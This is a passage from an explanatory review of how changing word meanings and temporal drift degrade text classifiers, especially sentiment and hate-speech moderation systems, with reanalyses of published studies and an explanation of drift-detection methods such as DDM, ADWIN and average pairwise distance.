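Outdated training explains only part of the 20% loss. Newly trained classifiers also started from lower scores in 2020, and annotators agreed less often, which suggests that the tweets had become harder to judge. Müller and Salathé acknowledge that even the retrained BERT classifiers were mediocre, so the exact size of the fall in support is uncertain.

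### Why some tasks age faster than others

How much accuracy a classifier loses depends less on the number of years since training than on whether the evidence for a label changes. Book-review classifiers held up for more than a decade, while most of the vaccine classifiers' decline happened within ten months. Someone who hated a novel in 2018 probably called it "boring" or "a waste of money", as an earlier reviewer would have. But arguments about gender equality or vaccines refer to current people, campaigns and events, which keep changing.

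The datasets' vocabulary fits this explanation. In both tweet collections studied by Alkhalifa and colleagues, about 60% of the distinct words occurred in only one year. The book reviews had more words that recurred every year and few that appeared or vanished for good. Their vocabulary also shrank over time, so later reviews contained fewer words that were absent from the early reviews used to train a classifier. This may be why the classifier's scores sometimes rose.

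The book-review task was also unusually easy because it used only one-star and five-star reviews, whose writers tend to make their opinion obvious in several ways. When one word's association becomes outdated, other words can outweigh it, as in the naive Bayes example. A classifier for lukewarm reviews might lose accuracy faster.

Events can change word usage within days, as they did in the datasets studied in *The challenges of temporal alignment on Twitter during crises* (Pramanick, Beck and colleagues, 2022). One dataset has about 22,000 tweets from 17 days around Hurricane Sandy's arrival in New York in 2012. In those tweets, "#irene" could refer to an earlier hurricane instead of a person, and people coined "pre-sandy" for the time before the storm. Over longer periods, social media and news also seem to be most affected by language change, according to Pramanick and colleagues' summary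 of the results of *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2022).

### Do newer models age more slowly?

Pretraining greatly reduces the loss from training on old labels. Agarwal and Nenkova repeated their experiments with a neural network that had no pretraining. When trained on the oldest labels instead of recent ones, it scored 22.0 points lower on Amazon sentiment and 20.6 points lower on news classification. The pretrained model RoBERTa scored 5.0 and 8.4 points lower.

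Switching to a newer model can help more than training on newer labels. A system for finding names in text scored 54.1 on tweets from 2019 when it used GloVe, a set of fixed word representations from 2014, and was trained on labels from 2014. Training on labels from 2018 raised the score to 63.0, while keeping the 2014 labels and replacing GloVe with RoBERTa raised it to 77.8. For sorting news, the two changes worked about equally well, scoring 78.1 and 78.2. Some of RoBERTa's advantage may come from pretraining on more recent text, in which case the advantage would shrink as RoBERTa aged.

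The evidence on model size is mixed. Agarwal and Nenkova found that larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa generally aged less than smaller ones. Lazaridou and colleagues found that larger models got worse at predicting text over time as much as smaller ones did, and that a model trained on newer text could beat one 60% larger trained only on older text. The two results are compatible because making a model larger adds no information about events after its training cutoff, such as who won an election, but may help it use other evidence in a text to choose the right label. In the LongEval comparison, larger versions scored higher than smaller ones except for RoBERTa on the 2021 tweets, but both sizes did worse on the later tweets than on those from 2016.

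These experiments used models from 2020 or earlier, so they don't show whether the models of 2026 lose accuracy more slowly. Current models train on much more text and may use context better, which should help with familiar words in new combinations but would not supply a sense that appeared after the training cutoff. The old test sets are of little use for measuring this, because a model with a 2025 cutoff may have trained on plenty of text from 2021, including the test tweets. A fair test needs newly labelled texts from after the model's cutoff and a comparison with a model trained on text from that later period.

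### How much of the loss comes from changed meanings?

None of the figures so far isolates the effect of changed word meanings. A classifier trained on news from 1987 may fail on news from 2004 because its training data doesn't include the new politicians and companies, even if every word it learned still means the same. Changes in label frequency can also affect accuracy. Agarwal and Nenkova sampled Amazon reviews at random without fixing the share of negative ones, so part of the recent model's five-point advantage may come from training on more current proportions.

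Lukes and Søgaard (2018), in *Sentiment analysis under temporal shift*, made the most direct attempt to find changes in polarity. They trained logistic regression classifiers, which add up word weights as naive Bayes does. On Amazon reviews from 2012 to 2014, classifiers trained on reviews from 2001–2004 were right 85.9% of the time, and those trained on reviews from 2008–2011 were right 87.7% of the time. To test whether new vocabulary explained this gap of 1.8 percentage points, they repeated the experiment with both groups of classifiers limited to the 5,000 words and two-word phrases most common in 2001. The newer classifiers still did better, so new vocabulary can't explain the whole gap.

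To see which words had changed, Lukes and Søgaard trained a separate classifier for each year and ranked words by how strongly they counted towards a positive label. "Incredible" fell from ninth in 2001 to 126th in 2008, while "great" rose from eleventh to second. The researchers then used such trends to choose words for a classifier, dropping those they expected to lose their polarity and adding those they expected to gain it. With 200 words, this improved accuracy by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points in every test year from 2010 to 2014.

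But a word can fall in these rankings without changing its meaning. The weight of "incredible" depends on which other words appear in the same reviews. If people increasingly write "incredible" together with "amazing", training can shift most of the weight to "amazing". Training also pushes the weights of rare words towards zero, so a word may lose rank because people use it less. And if Amazon sells more electronics and fewer books, "incredible" may appear in different kinds of sentences with the same meaning. Keeping the word list fixed removes none of these effects, and it doesn't keep the share of positive reviews fixed either. Some of the gap may well come from changed polarity, as Lukes and Søgaard argue, but their experiment doesn't show how much.

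Su, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Temporal Generalization of Pre-trained Language Models with Lexical Semantic Change*, approached the question through the mix of senses. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect sentences containing a given word from two periods and have BERT produce a contextual embedding of the word in each.
2. Sort the embeddings into clusters, which ideally correspond to senses.
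3. Calculate the share of uses in each cluster for each period, p and q, and compare them by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, H((p+q)/2) − (H(p)+H(q))/2. Here H is entropy, a measure of how evenly the uses are spread over the clusters. The divergence is zero if the shares have not changed.
4. Rank the words by this number and treat the highest as having changed most.

If the "excellent" sense of "sick" grows from 6% to 72% of uses, as in the earlier example, the divergence is about 0.26 (using natural logarithms).

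Su and colleagues hid words in scientific abstracts from 2017, 2019 and 2021 and had BERT predict them. BERT did much worse on the words whose usage had changed most than on randomly chosen words. It also did worse on them than on words chosen for their frequency or importance, so the result isn't just due to keywords being harder to predict. Su and colleagues then trained BERT further on new text, hiding the changed words more often than others to train it more on them. After fine-tuning on older labelled abstracts, this model sorted abstracts from 2021 by subject with an average F1 of 86.3. A model trained on randomly hidden words from the same text scored 84.4. On three other datasets the gains were between 0.8 and 1.7 points.

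It would be natural to conclude that changed meanings had caused the errors and that learning the new meanings removed them. Three of the study's own results make this doubtful:

- The method also selects names and numbers, whose meaning has not changed, as the researchers acknowledge. BERT's embeddings depend on the whole sentence, so a name that moves from one topic to another looks like a word with a new sense. In a sample of 1,000 words from their list of candidates, only 20 had a divergence above 0.10, and none exceeded 0.20.
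- Much of the gain came without any new text. When the researchers gave BERT its extra practice on text from the same year as the old labelled abstracts, hiding the selected words still raised the score by 1.0 point. With text from 2021 the gain was 1.9 points. About half of the improvement therefore seems to come from practising on informative words, whatever the year.
- Abstracts without any of the 100 most changed words improved as much as those with them. Across four training years, the average gain was 1.6 points for both groups, and in two of those years it was larger for the abstracts without the words. Su and colleagues suggest that less strongly changed words remained in that group, which is possible but hard to reconcile with such similar gains.

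Changed meaning is not the only possible explanation. *Efficient Continue Training of Temporal Language Model with Structural Information* links models' performance to words whose syntax (grammatical use in sentences) has changed. A word that moves into new topics is likely to have new neighbours and appear in new constructions, so methods for detecting changed meaning and changed syntax may pick out much the same words. Müller and Salathé also considered it very difficult, if not impossible, to separate changes in what the labels mean from changes in the texts.

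Changed meanings probably cause only a small part of the average loss on these datasets. Names and numbers aged fastest in the text-prediction experiments, and few of the words in Su and colleagues' sample had changed much. But a classifier can make very frequent errors on one word, as in the "sick" example, with little effect on the average. To measure such errors, researchers would need people to label the sense of a changed word in texts from a single year, then compare a classifier's accuracy on the old and new senses, using texts of similar length and topic to limit other differences. If an old classifier did well on the old sense and badly on the new one, that would be much stronger evidence of damage from changed meaning than a drop in its overall score.

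## What happens to hate-speech and moderation systems when words change?

Many moderation systems rely on a classifier, trained on posts that people have labelled as hateful or acceptable, to decide which posts to remove, hide or send to a human reviewer. Changes in word meaning can cause two opposite errors. If a harmless word becomes an insult, an outdated classifier lets abuse through (a false negative). If the people a slur was aimed at start using it for themselves, the classifier flags their friendly posts as abuse (a false positive).

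### New insults and reclaimed slurs

"Gammon" is a British word for a kind of ham. Around 2018, people began using it as an insult for white supporters of Brexit. A classifier trained on older text associates the word with food, so it may fail to flag a post that calls someone a gammon.

*Leveraging time-dependent lexical features for offensive language detection* (McGillivray, Alahapperuma and colleagues, 2022) lists 21 words whose newer offensive sense was more common in tweets from 2020 than in those from 2019, including "gammon", "snowflake", "karen" and "beta". In the 2019 sample, "beta" mostly referred to test versions of software and was never an insult, but eight uses in the 2020 sample were insults for men seen as weak. Such words can be very rare. "Gammon" occurred only six times in about 365,000 tweets from 2020, so errors on it would barely affect a classifier's overall accuracy.

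"Queer" was long a slur for gay people, but many of them now use it to describe themselves. A classifier that learned the word from abusive posts may remove their posts too, which harms the people it is supposed to protect. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) includes reclaimed slurs among the changes that affect moderation, and cites work by Zsisku, Zubiaga and Dubossarsky on the false positives they cause.

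In both cases the old use survives. Shops still sell gammon, and hostile speakers still use reclaimed slurs as slurs, so reversing the word's association would replace one error with the other. Even the full sentence may not show whether a reclaimed slur is meant as abuse, because the same words can be friendly from a member of the group and abusive from an outsider.

Words with both harmless and offensive uses already cause many errors. McGillivray and colleagues examined 297 tweets that their classifier had mislabelled, and two annotators agreed on the cause for 178 of them. In 96 cases, the classifier had flagged a harmless use of a word associated with offence. In 20, it had missed an insult that was not in its word list. The classifier relied on word lists and word counts, so a transformer would probably flag fewer harmless uses by mistake.

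### When users respond to the filter

In moderation, the classifier can itself cause drift. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini, 2025) describes how some users deliberately change their wording to avoid filters. When a website updates its classifier to recognise the new wording, those users, unlike a reviewer who calls a concert "sick", have a reason to change it again.

Stricter enforcement may speed up changes in word use, so the past rate of change is a poor guide to the future rate. If abusive users switch to an everyday word to evade moderation, new posts will contain both ordinary and abusive uses of it, and people have to judge which is which before a developer can retrain the classifier.

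It is hard to tell how much of the change is deliberate, because some of the misspellings that Ali and colleagues attribute to evasion are also common in casual writing.

### Did 20 models get worse at recognising hate speech?

Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. The models ranged from small versions of Google's open FLAN-T5 to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers instructed most of the models to classify each text as "respectful" or "toxic", without giving examples. They calculated F1 separately for hateful and non-hateful posts in each year.

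Between 2017 and 2022, F1 on hateful posts fell for 15 of the 20 models. It dropped from 0.76 to 0.60 for GPT-4o and from 0.72 to 0.50 for the large version of FLAN-T5. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that the models relied on older word associations, such as "gammon" with ham, and failed to recognise newer ones. This would be a form of the lexical overfitting described earlier.

But F1 on non-hateful posts rose for 19 of the 20 models. A smaller share of hateful posts would raise that score and lower F1 on hateful posts even if the models were as good as before. F1 on hateful posts would fall because, with fewer hateful posts and more harmless ones, a larger share of the posts a model flags would be harmless.

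The smallest FLAN-T5 never answered "toxic", so its results can be used to estimate the share of hateful posts in each year. A model that calls every post non-hateful has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p) on that class, where p is the share of non-hateful posts. The model's F1 rose from 0.671 in 2017 to 0.828 in 2022, so p rose from about 50% to 71%. The share of hateful posts was roughly 50% in 2017, then 38%, 33%, 32%, 30% and 29% in the following years. These figures are approximate because the model sometimes gave no valid answer.

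From these shares and the published F1 scores, we can estimate how many hateful posts each model caught and how many harmless ones it flagged:

| | GPT-4o, 2017 | GPT-4o, 2022 | FLAN-T5-large, 2017 | FLAN-T5-large, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on hateful posts | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| F1 on non-hateful posts | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Hateful posts caught | 80% | 80% | 78% | 69% |
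| Harmless posts flagged | 30% | 36% | 40% | 45% |

GPT-4o caught about the same proportion of hateful posts in both years. If h is the share of hateful posts, r the proportion of them caught and a the proportion of harmless posts flagged, then F1 on hateful posts is 2hr/(h + hr + (1 − h)a). With the 2017 values for GPT-4o (h = 0.5, r = 0.8, a = 0.3), this gives 0.76. Lowering only h, to 0.3, gives 0.64. The smaller share of hateful posts (label shift) therefore accounts for about three-quarters of GPT-4o's drop to 0.60. For FLAN-T5-large, the same calculation gives 0.58, which accounts for about two-thirds of its drop.

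The remaining differences may be due to chance. The scores are consistent with a sample of only 120 posts from 2017, compared with 719 from 2022. With about 60 hateful posts in the 2017 sample, the proportion of them caught has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points, as large as FLAN-T5-large's apparent decline.

Outdated training text is also an unlikely cause. The newest posts were from August 2022, and the training data ran later than that for both GPT-4o (October 2023) and FLAN-T5 (November 2022). The models could still have underweighted recent word senses, but GPT-4o's steady detection rate doesn't suggest that this made it miss more hate speech.

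The posts are a poor test of English slang. *Improving the Detection of Multilingual Online Attacks with Rich Social Media Data* (Haber, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) is the source of the dataset. English comments were filtered out and mainly Indonesian and Malay ones kept, so the "English version" used in Hatevolution is apparently a machine translation. Translation can replace a slang word with a standard one, or render it literally and lose the insult. Annotators also labelled "online attacks", a broader category than hate speech. Of the attacks in the full dataset, 71% were aimed at individuals and only 9% at social groups. All three annotators agreed on just under half of the comments.

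### Replacing one word with a neologism

The second Hatevolution experiment tested the effect of new words more directly. It used 341 pairs of sentences from NEO-BENCH, a test set for neologisms. The second sentence in each pair replaces one word or phrase of the first with a neologism that has the same meaning, so a model should give both sentences the same label. Three annotators judged whether the sentences were hateful.

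Six of the 20 models changed their label in more than 10% of pairs. FLAN-T5-large did so most often, in 16% of pairs, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. Some models never changed their label, but mostly because they gave every sentence the same one. Perspective API, Google's tool for scoring toxic comments, performed best. It changed its label in 3% of pairs and had the highest macro F1, 0.71.

These changes are errors, but they may have little to do with the words being new. A model that changes its label for "doomscrolling" might also do so for an ordinary synonym, which the experiment didn't test. Existing words with new senses, the kind of change most like "gammon", changed 5.3% of labels on average, compared with about 6.5% for newly coined words. Only about 6% of the sentences were hateful, judging by the scores of models that labelled everything harmless, so the experiment provides little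 evidence about how often a new insult gets past a filter.

### Do standard benchmarks predict these results?

Developers often check a model's safety on a static benchmark, a fixed set of labelled texts. Di Bonaventura and colleagues compared the models' rankings on four such benchmarks with their rankings in the two experiments. They reported eight rank correlations, ranging from −0.31 to 0.19, and concluded that static benchmarks are an unreliable guide to performance on changing language. With only 20 models, all eight 90% confidence intervals included zero, so even as published, the figures are weak evidence of a mismatch.

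The published correlations also don't match the published scores. Ranking the models by their macro F1 scores gives correlations between 0.57 and 0.75, which suggests an error in the original calculation. By the recalculated figures, static benchmarks predicted the results fairly well, at least in separating weak models from strong ones. The smallest FLAN-T5, for example, came last on the benchmark HateCheck and second to last on the Reddit posts.

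The benchmarks were less useful for choosing among the better models. The top three on HateCheck were versions of RoBERTa, with macro F1 scores from 0.83 to 0.95, but they ranked ninth to eleventh on the Reddit posts. Their developers had trained them on texts that people wrote to fool earlier versions, and Di Bonaventura and colleagues note that this method can produce unrealistic data. GPT-4o, which did best on the Reddit posts, was fifth on HateCheck. A website choosing a model should therefore test the candidates on its own recent posts, whether or not any words have changed.

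### Newspaper comments before and during the pandemic

Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, measured the effect of outdated training data by comparing an old classifier with a more recent one on the same texts. They used 256,173 comments submitted to one of Germany's largest newspapers between November 2018 and June 2020. Professional moderators had checked every comment before publication and rejected 6.6%. The dataset includes the rejected comments, which are missing from text collected from public websites.

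The researchers trained one classifier only on comments from before the test period, which began in November 2019. They trained another on the same number of comments from the whole 20 months, excluding those used for testing. They used an automated search to choose the algorithms, which took as input the frequencies of 3,000 words and two-word phrases. Over the whole test period, the classifier trained on older comments had an F1 of 0.590, and the one trained on comments from all 20 months had an F1 of 0.632.

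The gap widened when the pandemic began. The table shows F1 for four of the eight test months.

| Test month | Trained on earlier comments only | Trained on the whole period | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.655 | 0.693 | 0.038 |
| January 2020 | 0.641 | 0.651 | 0.010 |
| March 2020 | 0.525 | 0.642 | 0.117 |
| June 2020 | 0.473 | 0.572 | 0.099 |

The older-data classifier lost 0.18 between November and June, and the second classifier lost 0.12, so outdated training explains only part of the fall. The comments may have become harder to judge, or the share of rejected comments may have changed, since the researchers balanced the two classes across the whole dataset rather than within each month. The differences in the last column may still understate how much old data hurts performance, because only a third of the second classifier's training comments came from the test period.

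In another experiment, Justen and colleagues divided the comments into five four-month blocks, trained a classifier on each and tested it on the others. Classifiers lost up to 0.31 in F1 on later blocks but little or nothing on earlier ones. The researchers suggest that news vocabulary accumulates, so recent comments still mention older stories. However, the gender-equality classifiers in the previous section lost more on older tweets than on newer ones.

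Most of the new vocabulary concerned the pandemic. In March and April 2020, "Corona" appeared 3,019 times, along with words such as "Maskenpflicht" (the requirement to wear a mask). These words reflect new topics more than new meanings. The study therefore shows that moderation classifiers can become outdated within months, but not that changed meanings are the reason.

Justen and colleagues also point out that the correct label can change while the language stays the same. If a new law or an editor's decision makes the rules stricter, moderators start rejecting comments they would have accepted a month earlier. This is concept drift in the strict sense, since P(y|x) changes. New unlabelled text would not reveal the change, because it doesn't include the moderators' decisions.

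### Updating the list of offensive words

Labelling new posts is expensive, so some researchers have tried to update only the information a classifier uses about individual words. McGillivray and colleagues started with a classifier trained on 13,240 labelled tweets from late 2018 and 2019. They used unlabelled tweets to measure how much each word's use had changed between 2019 and 2020, and whether the word had become more common in negative tweets. They then gave the classifier these measurements as extra inputs.

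On tweets from 2020, the three added inputs raised the macro F1 of the classifier trained on 2019 tweets from 0.90 to 0.91. The original classifier also scored 0.91 when trained on millions of automatically labelled tweets from 2020. This suggests that information about changed words can stand in for new labels, but newer training data raised the score by only 0.01 over a single year, and one of the three inputs, based on the length of offensive words, had nothing to do with time. Despite the similar macro F1 scores, the classifier trained on 2020 tweets caught 98% of offensive tweets, while both classifiers trained on 2019 tweets caught 93%, a difference that matters to moderators. The 2020 training set was several hundred times larger, so newer language may not explain this advantage.

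Ali and colleagues built a system that expands the word list itself:

1. Start with 749 known toxic words.
2. Compute embeddings for the words in a collection of social media posts.
3. Select words whose embeddings are very similar to that of a known toxic word (a cosine similarity of at least 0.75, where 1 means the two point in the same direction).
4. Have people check the candidates. They rejected 36% as harmless or irrelevant.
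5. Give the classifier the expanded list.

The list grew to 1,433 words with embeddings from BERT. The accuracy of a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, rose from 0.79 with the original list to 0.85 with the expanded one.

This result shows that a longer list helps, but not that the system keeps up with changing language. The test tweets dated from 2016 and 2017, so a more complete list from that period might have worked as well. Ali and colleagues also blame language change for an older classifier's drop in accuracy from 90% to 76% on these tweets. But its developers published it in 2017, so there was little time for language to change. The two datasets also differ in how their creators chose and labelled the tweets, which seems a more likely explanation for the drop.

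The researchers tested a later version of their system, which combines the list with BERT, on 76,378 posts from 2021 and 2022. It flagged 663 posts and an existing moderation service flagged 678, with 598 in common. The posts that only the new system flagged included some containing "karen" and "sigma". The new system missed an insulting post containing "halfwits", which wasn't on its list. Nobody had labelled the full set of posts, so these counts don't show which system was more accurate.

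Ali and colleagues present the post "i am your local thot" as one of their successes. "Thot" is an insult for a woman considered promiscuous, but this writer is using it as a self-description, probably as a joke. Adding words to a list can help a system catch new insults but make it worse at recognising self-descriptions and reclaimed slurs.

### A lexicon of harmless and hateful senses

To handle both kinds of error, a system has to distinguish a word's senses. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) introduces a resource for testing this, which covers 19 English words with 117 dictionary senses, 73 neutral and 44 derogatory. "Snowflake", for instance, can mean a crystal of snow or be an insult for someone considered too sensitive, and "curry" can be a dish or an ethnic slur. The researchers checked how the words were used in American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and online posts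 from 2001 to 2024.

Franzese and colleagues began with 21,263 entries from existing lists of offensive words and narrowed them down with dictionary data, frequency limits and language models. In the last automated step, two versions of Google's Gemini 3 classified words as hateful or not, first in the role of a linguist from the early twentieth century and then as a modern one. A word became a candidate if the two classifications differed. The candidate lists from repeated runs of the same model overlapped by only about 20%, and those from different models by about 5%. The researchers therefore ran each model ten times, kept the 23 words that both had selected at least once, and removed four by hand.

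As a check, they confirmed that the procedure had found five words they already knew to have changed, including "snowflake". But the instructions for the historical role gave "snowflake" as an example of a word that was not offensive, which weakens the check. The final list is more trustworthy than the automated selection because people read each word's definitions and sample uses, but it can't show how common such changes are.

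All 19 words moved from neutral use towards insult. Franzese and colleagues attribute this to their sources, because the old newspapers rarely printed slurs and many of the modern posts come from extremist forums. They suggest studying reclaimed slurs in future work and cite MultiPRIDE, a 2026 competition on detecting reclaimed slurs in LGBTQ contexts.

Franzese and colleagues propose using the lexicon to check whether moderation systems flag harmless uses of words such as "curry" and miss the derogatory ones, but did not test any system themselves. This test would closely resemble the experiment proposed at the end of the previous section. It would also count missed insults and false alarms separately for each word, so a change in the share of hateful posts could not be mistaken for a change in the model's ability.

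## How can changed usage be detected in a running system?

The operator of a deployed classifier has every incoming text and the label the classifier gave it, but usually has few correct labels to check those labels against. This limits what the operator can learn about changed usage, and how soon.

### What unlabelled text cannot show

Suppose a shop receives exactly the same three reviews in two different years:

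| Review | Correct label, first year | Correct label, second year |
|---|---|---|
| "This board is sick" | negative | positive |
| "Broke after a week" | negative | negative |
| "Love it" | positive | positive |

Pure concept drift changes the correct labels but not the inputs. Given the same text, an unchanged classifier returns the same labels with the same confidence before and after the change, and the word counts and embeddings are identical too. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives the general rule that while the distribution of inputs stays the same, so does the distribution of any statistic calculated from them, whatever happens to the correct labels. Better embeddings or more text therefore would not help detect the change. When the paper tested such changes in two domains, none of its label-free measures moved.

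When a word's meaning changes, the words that appear with it usually change too. In the naive Bayes example, "sick" stayed at 0.5% of reviews, but the words around it could still change. Suppose "love" occurs in 20% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones, whether or not they contain "sick". As the share of "sick" reviews that are positive rises from 10% to 70%, the share of "sick" reviews that contain "love" rises from 6.5% to 15.5%.

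Detecting this change takes a lot of text. Among 10,000 reviews from each period, only 50 contain "sick", and about three of those would contain "love" before the change and eight after it, a difference that could easily be chance. With 40,000 reviews from each period, the counts would be 13 and 31, which chance is much less able to explain. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) notes that statistical tests in general need more data when a shift is smaller compared with the ordinary variation.

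A clear shift in unlabelled text could come from changed word usage, a new group of customers or a new product. An alarm based on unlabelled text is therefore a reason to check some labels.

### Watching the error rate

An operator who has correct labels can watch how often the classifier is wrong. *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams* (2023) describes this as the most widely adopted approach among detectors that use labels. One such detector, DDM (short for Drift Detection Method), resembles the control charts that factories use to monitor product quality:

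1. After each labelled text, calculate the error rate so far, p, and its standard deviation, s = √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of labelled texts.
2. Store the values of p and s from the moment when p + s was lowest.
3. Give a warning when p + s exceeds the stored p by two stored standard deviations.
4. Declare drift when it exceeds the stored p by three.

*Concept Drift Adaptation in Text Stream Mining Settings* (Garcia, Abilio and colleagues, 2023) reports that the warning and drift levels of control charts generally correspond to 95% and 99% statistical confidence. The operator can start collecting new training examples at the warning level, though the alarm does not show whether retraining will help.

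Suppose a classifier misclassifies 10% of its first 1,000 labelled reviews. The standard deviation is 0.0095, so the warning level is 0.119 and the drift level 0.128. If the error rate then jumps to 20%, the running average rises slowly, because the 1,000 earlier reviews still count. DDM gives a warning after a little over 100 more labelled reviews and declares drift after about 240.

The alarm depends on labelled reviews, and labelling takes time. If the company receives 500 reviews a day and its annotators label 40 of each day's reviews two weeks later, the alarm comes 20 days after the change. By then the classifier has processed 10,000 reviews and made about 1,000 more errors than it would have at its old error rate. *STUDD* (2021) warns that in many applications labels take too long to arrive, if they arrive at all.

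Labelling every text would shorten the wait, but *Time to Retrain?* (2024) calls this unrealistic given how fast production data arrives. Some detectors therefore use labels for only a subset of texts. *Request-and-Reverify* (2018) proposes a two-stage test for cases where labels are expensive.

DDM also detects drift more slowly the longer the error rate has been stable. After 10,000 stable reviews instead of 1,000, the same jump to 20% would take about 640 labelled reviews to trigger the drift alarm. ADWIN (Adaptive Windowing) avoids this by keeping a window of recent results, which grows while the error rate is stable. It repeatedly splits the window into an older and a newer part and compares their averages. When the averages differ by more than chance would plausibly allow, it reports drift and drops the older part, so old correct predictions no longer dilute new errors. The newer part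 must still contain enough labels for a reliable comparison.

Neither method is much use for detecting a change in a single rare word. The change in "sick" raises the overall error rate from 10% to 10.5% at most. Even after 100,000 stable reviews, DDM would need more than 70,000 further labels to declare drift. Checking only the reviews that contain "sick" takes far fewer labels. If the classifier labels all of these reviews negative, its error rate on them rises from 10% to 70%, or from an expected 2 errors in 20 labelled reviews to 14. But the operator has to know which word to check, and *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026) points out that most detectors indicate when drift happened but not where in the data.

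### Falling confidence and unfamiliar texts

Confidence is easy to monitor because a classifier produces it with every prediction. In *Zero-Training Temporal Drift Detection for Transformer Sentiment Models*, Bansal and Gangwani (2025) ran three ready-made sentiment models on 12,279 social media posts already labelled for sentiment. The posts were tweets from the Covid-19 pandemic and Reddit posts from the 2020 US election. On the pandemic tweets, accuracy fell by up to 23.4% and confidence by up to 13.1%. On the election posts, accuracy fell by up to 15.6% and confidence by up to 7.7%.

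Bansal and Gangwani describe the correlation between falling confidence and falling accuracy as strong, but they give no coefficient. Chance may also explain much of the largest falls. The pandemic dataset has 9,874 tweets over about 390 days, or roughly 25 a day. With so few tweets, the accuracy of a model that is right 73% of the time will vary by about nine percentage points from day to day, and the worst of several hundred days could easily be 20 points below average. If the largest falls compare single days, as the study's formulas suggest, they are weak evidence of drift.

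The study also reports that its method detected every drift event, while four methods based on text representations detected between 25% and 75%. However, the result listed for its own method is the fall in accuracy, which requires labels to calculate, so the comparison doesn't show that confidence alone would have detected the drift.

Both datasets cover major news events, which bring unfamiliar topics and names. The classifier's confidence may well fall on such texts. A familiar word with a new meaning is harder to detect from confidence, because the classifier can make wrong predictions with high confidence.

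Instead of monitoring the model's confidence, an operator can compare the embeddings of new texts with those of the training texts. The simplest test averages each set and measures the distance between the two averages. Other tests compare the full distributions, or train a second classifier to tell old texts from new ones and treat its success as a sign of drift. These tests also detect changes of topic that may not harm the model, such as when a bookshop that uses a sentiment classifier starts selling headphones. Request-and-Reverify names false positives as the main drawback of detectors that work without labels.

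### Measuring change one word at a time

A change in "sick" has little effect on the average embedding of all reviews, so it is better to compare the word's own contextual embeddings. Take n₁ uses of the word from the first period, with embeddings a₁, a₂ and so on, and n₂ uses from the second, with embeddings b₁, b₂ and so on. The average pairwise distance is

APD = (1/(n₁n₂)) Σᵢ Σⱼ (1 − cos(aᵢ, bⱼ))

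where cos is the cosine similarity of two embeddings. Unlike the method of Su and colleagues, this one doesn't require sorting the uses into senses.

The average pairwise distance (APD) between earlier and later uses can be misleading for words that have always had several senses. Suppose two uses of a word have a distance of 0 if they share a sense and 1 if they don't. If the "excellent" sense of "sick" grows from 6% to 72% of uses, the APD is 0.06 × 0.28 + 0.94 × 0.72, or about 0.69. But a word whose uses have always been split evenly between two senses has an APD of 0.50, the same as a word whose newer sense has grown from 6% to 50%.

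Subtracting the mean of the two within-period distances from the APD solves this problem. In the simplified example, the result is (p − q)², where p and q are the shares of the new sense in the two periods. This is 0.44 for "sick" and zero for any word whose mix of senses has stayed the same. Real embeddings also vary with topic and sentence structure, so the correction is less exact in practice.

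Keidar, Opedal and colleagues (2022), in *Slangvolution*, used APD to compare slang with standard words in tweets from 2010 and 2020. They trained RoBERTa further on text from Urban Dictionary, a website where users define slang, and collected 200 to 500 tweets per word for each year. They chose between versions of APD by comparing each version's ranking of 37 English words with human judgements of how much each word had changed. The best version, which combined cosine distance with straight-line distance, had a rank correlation of 0.489 with the human judgements. This is moderate agreement, and probably an overestimate, because they chose the best of many versions using the same 37 words.

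Slang words had an average score of 0.564 for change in meaning, compared with 0.648 for standard words. Their frequency changed more, with both the steepest rises and the steepest falls. "Duckface", a pose for photographs, kept its meaning but largely dropped out of use. The main analysis left out words with both slang and standard senses, such as "tool" and "sick", so slang's lower average is weak evidence that an operator need not worry much about slang changing its meaning. "Anticlockwise" had the highest change score, which makes it doubtful that the measure tracked meaning alone.

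### Dating a change

Comparing two periods shows how far a word has moved but not when. For that, Kulkarni, Perozzi and colleagues (2014), in *Statistically Significant Detection of Linguistic Change*, trained a separate set of word embeddings on each month or year of text and rotated and stretched them into a common coordinate system. Each word's distance from its starting position then formed a time series, which they searched for a lasting jump:

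1. For each period, express the word's distance in standard deviations from the average word's distance, since all words drift a little.
2. At every possible break in the series, subtract the average before it from the average after it.
3. Shuffle the series 1,000 times and repeat the calculation. The p-value of a break is the share of shuffled series with a larger jump at the same point.
4. Among the periods in which the word stands at least 1.75 standard deviations above average, choose the one with the lowest p-value.

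In Amazon film reviews, the method detected that "streaming" shifted from describing sunlight to describing video in 2008. On Twitter, it detected a shift in "candy" towards the game Candy Crush in April 2013. The dates are approximate, since the method placed the change in "sandy" in September 2012, before Hurricane Sandy struck the United States in late October.

Kulkarni and colleagues also tried tracking only how often people used each word. This method flagged "her", which became more common in books around the 1960s without changing its meaning. Searches for both "hurricane" and "sandy" soared in October 2012, but only "sandy" gained a new sense.

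In a running system, the method needs several periods of text after a change to confirm that the jump has lasted, and a great deal of text in each. The Twitter experiment used about 100 million tweets over two years. Testing every word also produces false alarms. In a vocabulary of 100,000 words, about 100 would have a p-value below 0.001 by chance at any given break, though the 1.75 threshold removes some of them. Many of the changes the method found involve the names of products, films or games, which matter less to a sentiment classifier than to a search engine.

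### How well do these methods recognise a new meaning?

Testing a detector requires text with labelled changes, and very little exists. Garcia and colleagues surveyed the field and found only one dataset with labelled drift, which marks changes of sentiment during a football match. Their survey has since been updated to cover 48 papers published up to August 2024.

*TempoWiC* (Loureiro, 2022) breaks the problem into judgements about pairs of tweets. The two tweets in each of its 3,297 pairs share a word and were posted about a year apart, and the task is to decide whether the word has the same meaning in both. The word list started with 210 words that had suddenly become popular. Annotators kept those whose meaning seemed to differ in more than three of the first ten pairs, and removing words on which they disagreed too much left 34. Most surges in popularity therefore came without a clear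 change of meaning.

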